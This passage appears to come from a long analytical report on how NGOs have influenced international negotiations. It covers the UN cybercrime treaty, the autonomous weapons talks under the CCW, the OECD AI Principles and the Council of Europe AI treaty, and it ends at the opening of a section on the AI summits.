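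The hardest question was whether outsiders could attend the conference's subsidiary bodies, the smaller technical groups where officials would discuss particular problems. Opponents said these were meetings between governments. They wanted broad rights to object to organisations and limits on criticism of states. Supporters pointed to the UN's treaty on organised crime, which keeps observers out of its working groups. Tennant's organisation argues that this exclusion is a main reason nobody can tell how well states are carrying out that treaty. It has an interest, since it would like to attend, but officials reviewing one another's work in private have little reason to publicise failures.

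The Brazilian chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia, offered a compromise, but the African Group formally rejected it on the last day. A Mexican proposal then became the basis for further talks. It would let NGOs into the subsidiary bodies, but they would have to reapply for every session, would have few chances to speak and could not mention the situation in particular countries. Under that last restriction, an NGO could not tell the conference that a named government had used the treaty to obtain an exile's emails, which is the sort of evidence a review would need.

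The dispute remains unresolved. On 25 November 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) described the terms of participation as still contested after months of informal talks that NGOs could hardly follow. The next formal session is in January 2027. The delay has done little practical damage so far, because the treaty is far from taking effect and UNODC still invites the organisations approved in 2022 to the committee's own sessions. But supporters of NGO access are in a weaker position than in 2021, when they won by outvoting their opponents. In 2026 the committee sought consensus, and the African Group's refusal was enough to prevent it.

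Governments are also due to consider a supplementary protocol in January, and NGOs may have to repeat much of their earlier work. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand first want evidence of a gap in existing law. The conference cannot consider adopting a protocol until 60 states have joined the treaty, so NGOs have time to press their case with national parliaments, many of which must approve ratification.

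## Autonomous weapons

Academics and NGOs raised the subject of autonomous weapons, and governments took it up from them. On cyber security, by contrast, Russia raised both state conduct in cyberspace and cybercrime at the UN, and NGOs then tried to change what governments were already discussing. UN guidance cited by the legal news service Jurist describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A soldier who steers a drone by video link chooses what it hits, but an autonomous drone is sent over an area and attacks whatever its software matches to a stored description, such as the shape of a tank. The soldier who sends it may not know in advance which vehicle it will strike, or when.

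### How the subject reached the agenda

In 2009 four academics, including the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Chesterman dates the first efforts to regulate military AI globally to around that time. ICRAC had little success with governments for three years. Larger organisations then joined the effort. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. The following April, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and other groups launched the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. One of its founders was Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign against landmines.

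Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, introduced the subject of autonomous weapons to the UN. He was the special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council to report on that topic. In his 2013 report he asked states to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on international rules. When the Council debated the report that May, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons, agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

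The campaign had taken seven months from its launch to get the issue on the agenda. Governments might have taken it up without the campaign, but probably later. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had already warned the UN about armed robots in 2010. The US Defense Department issued its own policy on autonomous weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, so its officials must have been working on it for some time. But that policy governed only American forces, and no government is known to have asked for international talks before the NGOs did. Heyns, who drew on NGOs' work but did not represent them, called for a moratorium, which Chesterman credits with helping to move the topic onto the agenda.

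### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a small British NGO and a founding member of the campaign, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this could mean very little, since a person who presses a button whenever a computer recommends an attack is also, in a sense, in control. It wanted the person to understand the target and its surroundings well enough to make a real decision about each attack.

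Suppose an officer launches a drone that will attack any tank it finds within twenty kilometres over the next six hours. She knows the area is clear of civilians now, but she cannot know who will be near a tank five hours later. If she limits the drone to one field for ten minutes, while she watches the field and can call the drone back, she has much more control over what happens, even though the software may be identical. Many treaty proposals therefore limit the time, area and type of target as well as the weapon itself.

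States quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". Several delegations used it at the first CCW meeting in 2014, and in 2015 an official Dutch advisory council put it in the title of a report on autonomous weapons. The phrase was vague enough for governments to support it while disagreeing about how much control they wanted. The United States objected to this vagueness and preferred its own policy's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which say that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons but do not mention meaningful human control. By 2025 the draft text under discussion combined the two wordings as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

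The NGOs therefore changed how diplomats described the problem, which is easier to show than any effect on what states have agreed. The phrase can be traced to one organisation and one year, unlike the wording on the internet's core, which partly consisted of standard computer security terms. Thirteen years later, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the phrase in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal it published during that November's negotiations.

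### NGOs and the Red Cross in the CCW

The CCW has separate protocols on particular weapons. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and campaigners hoped that governments would deal with autonomous weapons in the same way. After three years of informal meetings, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Unlike the closed UN groups on cyber security with the same name, this group is open to any member of the convention, and NGOs can normally observe.

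NGOs attend as observers and cannot vote. They may speak in formal meetings by long-standing practice, and they hand out papers and hold side events. Academics could also take part in the early meetings as invited experts. In 2014 Sharkey debated the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thought robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers.

These rights depend on the meeting being formal. In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked the expert group's basic procedural decisions. After two days the Brazilian chair made the session informal so that delegates could talk. Stop Killer Robots reported that this ended the live stream. The campaign asked for the stream to continue and the chair agreed, but Russia refused. *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, from Reaching Critical Will, a monitoring project that supports disarmament,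 noted that delegates objected to the exclusion of NGOs. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the annual meeting in November 2024 was also made informal, because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted observers.

The ICRC also attends without a vote, but its standing differs from the campaign's. It is a private Swiss body, but states have given it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war, so governments expect it to comment on the law. It stays neutral and does not belong to Stop Killer Robots. In the CCW it drew attention to the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target, which now appear in most definitions of autonomous weapons. This let delegates discuss the weapons without first agreeing on how intelligent a machine had to be to count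 as one.

In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and on those designed to attack people, with limits on all others. Many governments and NGOs favour a similar combination of bans and limits. In October 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Their appeal gave the campaign a more authoritative deadline than an NGO could have set.

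### Votes in the General Assembly

The CCW decides everything by consensus. Its Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was one of the larger meetings at which members can decide to negotiate new protocols, but it ended without a conclusive agreement on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* quotes the campaign's complaint that the result did not reflect the will of the vast majority of states. In Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, Richard Moyes of Article 36 called on government leaders to "draw a moral and legal line for humanity".

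Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where every member can vote and no state has a veto. Austria led the first resolution there in 2023. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, which every member can attend. The full Assembly later adopted each resolution.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
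| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The secretary-general should collect views from states, and invite those of the ICRC, NGOs, scientists and companies |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | States should hold open consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW members should finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiating |

These resolutions gave NGOs new opportunities to send their views to the secretary-general and take part in the New York consultations, where Russia could not exclude them by withholding consensus. The consultations also included countries that do not belong to the CCW. But the resolutions could not make the CCW act. The convention's members met in Geneva days after the committee's 2024 vote and made no notable progress, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

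The votes also overstate support for a treaty, because a government could vote for more discussion without wanting binding rules. The United States voted for the first two resolutions but joined Russia and Israel in voting against the third. Human Rights Watch counted more than 120 states in favour of a treaty by 2025. Stop Killer Robots published a lower figure during the 2026 Review Conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty. Either count would be a large majority of the CCW's 128 members, if most of the states counted are members.

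### Before the Seventh Review Conference

The expert group was due to report to the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The members had trouble finding someone to preside over the conference, and Reaching Critical Will suggested that earlier procedural fights had discouraged delegations from taking the role. Ambassador Thöni of Switzerland eventually took the post.

The expert group met for the last time in September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted whether the countries would agree on rules. The group did adopt a report, but it was heavily diluted. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the Review Conference launch negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028.

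Russia first acted before the conference opened, refusing on 12 and 13 November to let two smaller CCW meetings adopt their agendas unless the other members restricted observers. Under the conditions described in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), observers could speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and any member that thought one had broken this rule could stop the whole session of observers' statements. Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The conditions would have applied equally to NGOs. Ireland called them "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Panama, Britain and the United States objected too, although the United States opposed the treaty that many of the observers had come to demand.

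### Five days in Geneva

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the conference's agenda in the same dispute, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other countries again got round its veto by talking informally. Citing Politico, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the webcast stopped and Russia kept observers out. On the first day, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

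A clear majority backed the seven states' proposal early in the week. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year instead of two. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, which matches what these states wanted but does not show whether the ICRC persuaded them.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. However, the Associated Press and Politico report the same outcome. The table shows how the central sentence changed.

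| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
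| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Treaty supporters made most of these concessions to bring in Russia and the United States. Russia still rejected the 2:00 draft, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

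The CCW's expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The group does not yet know whether it is writing a treaty, and it cannot vote if it fails to reach consensus. Both are bigger obstacles to a treaty than the word "elaborate" in its mandate. The UN committee that wrote the cybercrime treaty was also told to "elaborate" one, but it knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and it could vote. Russia or the United States can block the text in the CCW group, and can later stop the CCW's members from adopting it as a protocol.

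The missing words "prohibitions and restrictions" are also weak evidence of what NGOs nearly won. They match the combination of bans and limits that the ICRC and the campaign had wanted for years, but a drafter could have taken them from the CCW's full title, which refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on weapons.

### The objections and the campaign's reply

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. It also wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it argued that autonomy could make weapons more accurate and so protect civilians, and that a broad ban would forfeit this benefit. Both countries also have a military interest in the weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October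 2026, a month before the conference.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that would not necessarily be a protocol. Even if Russia had stayed away, the seven states would have struggled to reach consensus on their original text.

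Existing law binds an officer who launches an autonomous weapon just as it binds one who fires a missile. Neither may attack civilians, and both must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The campaign and most of the governments present answer that these laws were written for human decisions. In the example of the drone and the tanks, the officer has to judge the harm to civilians before she knows where or when the attack will take place. A court might struggle to decide whether to blame her, the manufacturer or nobody for a mistake. This is a good argument for more precise rules, but it does not by itself show that they should be binding or cover every autonomous weapon.

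After the conference, Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already deploying the technology. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road", according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that works on the risks of AI, blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

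Switzerland defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. The members agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, and to do so by a set date. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the members probably could not have agreed on a stronger text.

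### The landmine precedent

NGOs have twice helped to move negotiations on a weapons treaty out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When the CCW's members met in 1995 and 1996, they agreed only to restrict the use of mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa a year later to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, with the campaign attending as an observer. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

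Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, the states party to the CCW failed to agree to start negotiations, and Norway invited willing states to hold their own. NGOs again took part, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

Both campaigns had a government willing to host the talks and put its reputation behind them, which may have mattered as much as the NGOs' own work. Before the November 2026 conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other states to prepare a "parallel process" on autonomous weapons. Løvold concluded afterwards that states serious about protecting people would have to look outside the CCW.

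A separate treaty process could let supporters keep their original text, use majority voting and include NGOs. The treaty could also influence countries that did not join. The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but afterwards it almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years. If a similar stigma attached to machines that choose human targets, manufacturers might find fewer buyers and banks might refuse to finance them. Petrova's finding that both earlier norms spread despite opposition from the great powers supports this argument.

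Landmines were an easier target for campaigners than autonomous weapons. By the 1990s mines had injured or killed large numbers of civilians, and campaigners could bring survivors to meetings. Most of the harm from autonomous weapons is still a prediction. According to the Associated Press, activists say armed drones have struck targets on their own in a few conflicts, but widespread use has not begun. Mines were also old and of limited military value, whereas many armies expect autonomy to be decisive, particularly where the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Inspectors can find a stockpile of mines, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone's software requires human approval before it fires.

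The war in Ukraine has also weakened the precedent. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. For these five neighbours, joining a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would mean giving up weapons that their most likely enemy could still use, and some would probably refuse.

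The General Assembly offers a compromise between the CCW and a treaty among willing states. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within days the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The treaty regulates arms sales instead of banning a weapon, so China gave up less by joining than Russia or the United States would by accepting limits on autonomous weapons. Even so, a process open to every UN member would make it easier for reluctant states to join later.

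Leaving the CCW now would probably produce a stronger text sooner, but with little immediate effect on the armies closest to using these weapons. Waiting until 2028 keeps their governments in the negotiations, but gives them two more years to develop the weapons and no reason to compromise. Supporters could reduce these disadvantages by preparing a text and finding a host for separate talks while the expert group works. Russia and the United States would then have to weigh a veto in Geneva against the risk that other states would write the rules without them.

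## The Council of Europe AI treaty and the OECD AI Principles

In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia could remove observers by forcing a meeting to become informal. Two other organisations give outsiders more secure places. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, has permanent committees through which outsiders advise it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, admits NGOs as observers to the committees that prepare its treaties. Both produced early international texts on AI. An NGO's president sat in the group that prepared the first draft of the OECD AI Principles, but governments wrote the Council of Europe treaty in a group that NGOs could not enter.

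### Four committees and an expert group

Business and trade unions have had recognised advisory committees at the OECD since 1962. After a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008, the OECD added two more for digital policy: the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and a committee for the internet's technical community. All four can attend meetings of the OECD's digital policy committee, speak and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote. NGOs take part by joining CSISAC, which chooses its own representatives, so governments do not vet each NGO as they do at the UN.

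In 2018 the digital policy committee asked a group of more than 50 experts to propose principles for AI. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. Its members included government officials, academics, engineers, trade unionists and staff of companies such as Microsoft and Google. Marc Rotenberg, then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American NGO that had helped to found CSISAC, was also a member. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Governments then negotiated over its proposal in the committee, and the OECD adopted the AI Principles on 22 May 2019.

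The OECD AI Principles are not legally binding. They set out five principles for anyone who develops or runs AI systems, covering benefits to people and the planet, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. They also make five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change.

### What civil society asked for

The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence are the best public record of what the NGOs wanted. A coalition coordinated by EPIC published them in October 2018, while the expert group was at work. Their twelve rights, duties and prohibitions include a right to know "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind an AI decision about oneself. Under the OECD's text, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it.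 The guidelines also include a right to "human determination", meaning a final decision by a person. The OECD's text mentions "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard.

The second match is stronger evidence than the first, because "human determination" is an unusual phrase where most officials would have written "human oversight". The first could have come from European data protection law, which had for years given people a right to learn the logic of automated decisions. Rotenberg was in the group, so the NGOs probably influenced the wording, although only the group's working drafts could show who proposed it.

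The OECD's text weakened the NGOs' demands considerably. Rights in the guidelines became things that developers "should" do. The guidelines would also have prohibited secret profiling and stopped governments from giving each citizen a single general-purpose score, whereas the OECD's text has no prohibitions. Some of the trade unions' language on labour rights, "social dialogue" and a "fair transition" for workers does appear in the text, but OECD governments had used such terms long before they discussed AI.

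### From the OECD to the G20 and into law

Forty-two countries, six of them outside the OECD, initially backed the Principles. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text, which brought in China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that all 38 OECD members, ten other states and the EU now support the Principles. The members of one expert group therefore had a say, over a few months, in a text that dozens of governments later accepted with little change.

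The definition of an AI system is the part of the OECD Principles that spread most clearly into law. The US Congress copied the 2019 definition almost word for word into an act on federal AI research in 2020. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both use close versions of the new one. A shared definition mainly helps governments and companies, because a firm can work out once whether its product counts as AI, but it gives the people affected no new protection.

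The OECD revised the Principles in May 2024, largely because of generative AI. The new text adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The NGOs' guidelines had included a duty to shut down any system that humans could no longer control, but by 2024 many governments were discussing the same thing. The revision also covers disinformation and the environment. But it replaces "human determination", the 2019 phrase that the NGOs could most plausibly call their own, with "human agency and oversight", and developers now need to explain the factors and logic behind a result only "where feasible and useful".

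### An open committee in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe prepared its treaty in two committees. The first, CAHAI, examined from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible and what it should contain. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) counts 129 representatives, including those of 26 internet companies and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. Only the member states could vote, but the others could speak, send written comments and join the working groups.

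Observers needed the governments' approval. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, recalls in *Council of Europe starts drafting AI Treaty* that the heads of the national delegations unanimously accepted it as an observer. According to Hoxtell, admission normally required full consensus among the member states, so one government could keep an NGO out, as at the UN. Once admitted, though, an NGO kept its seat for years.

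The second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Earlier observers stayed on, without a vote and at their own expense. In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group for "potential Parties" only, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). This excluded NGOs from the Council of Europe's member countries but admitted the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which are not members but could join the future treaty.

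### Who closed the door

According to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) by the International Chamber of Commerce, which was an observer, the United States proposed the drafting group, and Canada and Britain supported the proposal. The report on the September meeting does not name the state that proposed it. The news site Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the Americans wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Officials similarly told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking, and that they thought governments would talk more frankly and finish sooner on their own.

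The committee may not have properly agreed to this. The ICC wrote that the committee had not formally approved the proposal and that the minutes presented it as approved. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the United States had put pressure on the secretariat. But the Council of Europe's (2022) list of decisions from the September meeting includes the drafting group. The accounts are compatible if the chair treated a lack of objections as consent.

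Six observers, including the German NGO AlgorithmWatch and the Conference of International NGOs of the Council of Europe (CINGO), wrote to the chair in protest, asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it. The committee discussed their letter in January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) notes that four member states supported closer observation, and the ICC mentions Slovenia and Austria as sympathetic. Britain and the EU then suggested upholding the decision, and the other governments agreed. At the same meeting the committee admitted four more organisations as observers, among them the European consumer federation BEUC, but observers remained excluded from the drafting group.

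As a substitute, the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, offered a plenary open to observers before and after each drafting session. Within days of a session, observers would receive the new text with the reasons for each change, and they could propose amendments. This gave NGOs far more access than they ever had in the UN's closed expert groups on cyber security. In practice, Hoxtell found, observers had little time to comment and could not consult their own members because the drafts were classified. Some NGOs repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them.

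The NGOs also protested in public. In 2023, Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes published *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* on Verfassungsblog. Rotenberg had sat in the OECD's drafting group four years earlier and now belonged to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the observers shut out in Strasbourg. The three pointed out that civil society had taken part when the Council of Europe recently modernised its data protection convention. They also complained that many delegates now came from economic ministries and had no background in human rights.

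Statewatch, a British NGO that monitors state power, published the first draft with governments' comments. The Council of Europe released a revised draft in February 2023. Switzerland had already asked for publication in its September 2022 comments, so the protests may have sped up the release but probably did not cause it.

### Does the treaty bind companies?

NGOs wanted the treaty to cover private companies in the same way as public authorities. Companies make many of the decisions that AI influences, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted to cover companies by default but let a state opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, with other companies covered only if a state opted in. Canada, Japan and Britain sided with the United States.

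Hoxtell, who interviewed participants, attributes the American position mainly to domestic law. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the Biden administration's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could not easily promise measures that their government had no power to take at home, and NGOs in Strasbourg had little chance of changing that.

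It is unclear whether the treaty's early drafts covered private companies. Statewatch read the first one, from 2022, as applying only to AI in the public sector. The committee's report describes "additional requirements" for public bodies, which suggests that the other provisions applied more widely, though some delegations at the committee's meeting argued for concentrating on the public sector. The talks reached a stalemate over the issue in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

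NGOs replied with an open letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, asking governments to cover both sectors equally. CAIDP said that over 90 other organisations and academics supported the letter. The negotiators finished in March without meeting this demand.

Article 3 of the final text is a compromise that leans towards the American position. A state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It has to declare which it will do, a requirement the Commission had argued for.

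Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. If a Norwegian bank uses AI to reject loan applications, the government must ensure that customers can challenge those decisions once the treaty binds Norway. Ukraine chose to take other measures instead. It must still address the risks, but it could argue that guidance for banks was enough. If the police in either country hired a company to run a similar system for them, the treaty would apply in full.

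PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, unanimously called the different treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies. Its opinion came after the negotiators had settled the text and did not change the treaty, but it gave NGOs an argument for national debates about ratification.

### The exemption for national security

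The United States and the Commission swapped positions on national security. The 2022 draft left out military matters because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence. Governments then argued about whether to exempt national security too, which would also cover intelligence services and some police work. NGOs opposed any blanket exemption, and the United States also wanted the treaty to cover national security. According to Hoxtell's interviews, American officials feared that a country such as China could otherwise join the treaty and keep using AI for repression in the name of security.

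The Commission could not agree because the EU's member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act and had given it no mandate to include security in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way.

| | Private companies | National security |
|---|---|---|
| NGOs | Cover them like public authorities | No blanket exemption |
| European Commission | Cover them unless a state opts out | Exempt it |
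| United States | Leave them out unless a state opts in | Cover it |
| Final treaty | States must address the risks but choose how | Exempt, on the understanding that states respect international law |

On each question, one of the two strongest negotiators sided with the NGOs, but the NGOs still lost. Each time, the opposing negotiator could credibly say that it had no authority to agree, because the Americans had no domestic law on AI companies and the Commission had no mandate on security. NGOs in the drafting room would have faced negotiators with the same limits, so their absence probably did not decide either question.

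NGOs did claim one gain on security. The exemption comes with the understanding that states will act consistently with international law, including human rights law, and respect their own democratic institutions. A participant described this to Hoxtell as a victory for civil society. The gain is modest, because human rights law binds those states anyway. The secretariat had also told the committee in September 2022, before the drafting group first met, that leaving out defence would not reduce people's existing protection under international law. The idea was therefore already under discussion, though NGOs may have helped to get it into the treaty.

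### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, none of which has signed separately.

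The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. So far only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act.

The governments that accepted weaker rules on companies did so largely to attract more countries, above all the United States. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, so the treaty does not yet bind it. The Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order that the American position was based on. Because the AI Act already bound companies in the EU, the Commission gave up less by accepting weaker rules than people in countries without such a law did.

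### What the observers changed

Government officials told Hoxtell that NGOs had influenced their positions and some of the language, especially in the Explanatory Report that accompanies the treaty. The report is not binding, but the European Court of Human Rights could use it to interpret the treaty. NGOs got a passage on assessing AI's environmental impact added to the report.

Hoxtell's main example of NGO influence in the treaty itself is Article 16, which requires states to ensure that AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed. However, by the end of 2021 the earlier committee, CAHAI, had already recommended such assessments, and the first draft of the treaty had a chapter on them. If NGOs deserve credit, it is probably for their work in CAHAI's working groups and for defending the idea afterwards.

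Governments weakened other parts of that draft once they were drafting alone. In September 2022 it still defined practices that states might prohibit, including some kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. The final treaty names no such practices and leaves each state to consider whether it needs a ban or moratorium. NGOs had asked for explicit prohibitions. Excluding NGOs from the drafting may have made the prohibitions easier to drop, but many governments also wanted a flexible text that more countries could join.

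Companies were also excluded from the drafting group, but this did them little harm. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the wider process. They wanted general principles, no new direct obligations and a definition of AI close to the OECD's, and most governments wanted much the same. Hoxtell found that companies said little and that their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after July 2023, when they could see that the draft posed no great threat to them.

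A standing seat without a place in the drafting group is therefore most useful to an NGO that needs to persuade governments of something new, and even then mainly before they start drafting. The seat lets the NGO see successive texts, find sympathetic delegations and comment on the details. The 2012 survey that linked access to self-rated influence did not distinguish between attending a plenary and drafting the text.

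The seat gave NGOs much less influence over questions that governments had already settled at home. EU governments decided the Commission's position on security during their negotiations over the AI Act, and in November 2022 they gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate the treaty. NGOs that wanted a different result in Strasbourg first had to win the argument in Brussels and the national capitals.

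Most of the CAI's observers will have another chance to exert influence, because the committee on digital technologies that replaced it in 2026 admitted 24 of them, according to a Council of Europe committee document (2026). If the treaty takes effect, its members will also hold regular conferences to review how states apply it. NGOs can then report on what governments have done about companies, which governments may be slow to disclose themselves.

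## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 have no secretariat and no standing rules on participation, so NGOs have to seek access again from each new host. At the Council of Europe, by contrast, an NGO that became an observer kept its seat for years. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain ran the second from Seoul in May 2024, France and India led the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

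| Summit | Who attended | Main texts and their supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 100 people, by invitation | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI: 28 governments |
| Seoul, 2024 | Invited guests, partly online | Leaders' declaration: ten countries and the EU. Safety commitments: 16 companies at first |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 people, by invitation | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries, but not the United States or Britain |
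| New Delhi, 2026 | About 600,000 people, with entry for the general public | Declaration on sharing the benefits of AI: 89 countries and two international organisations |

### The guests at Bletchley Park

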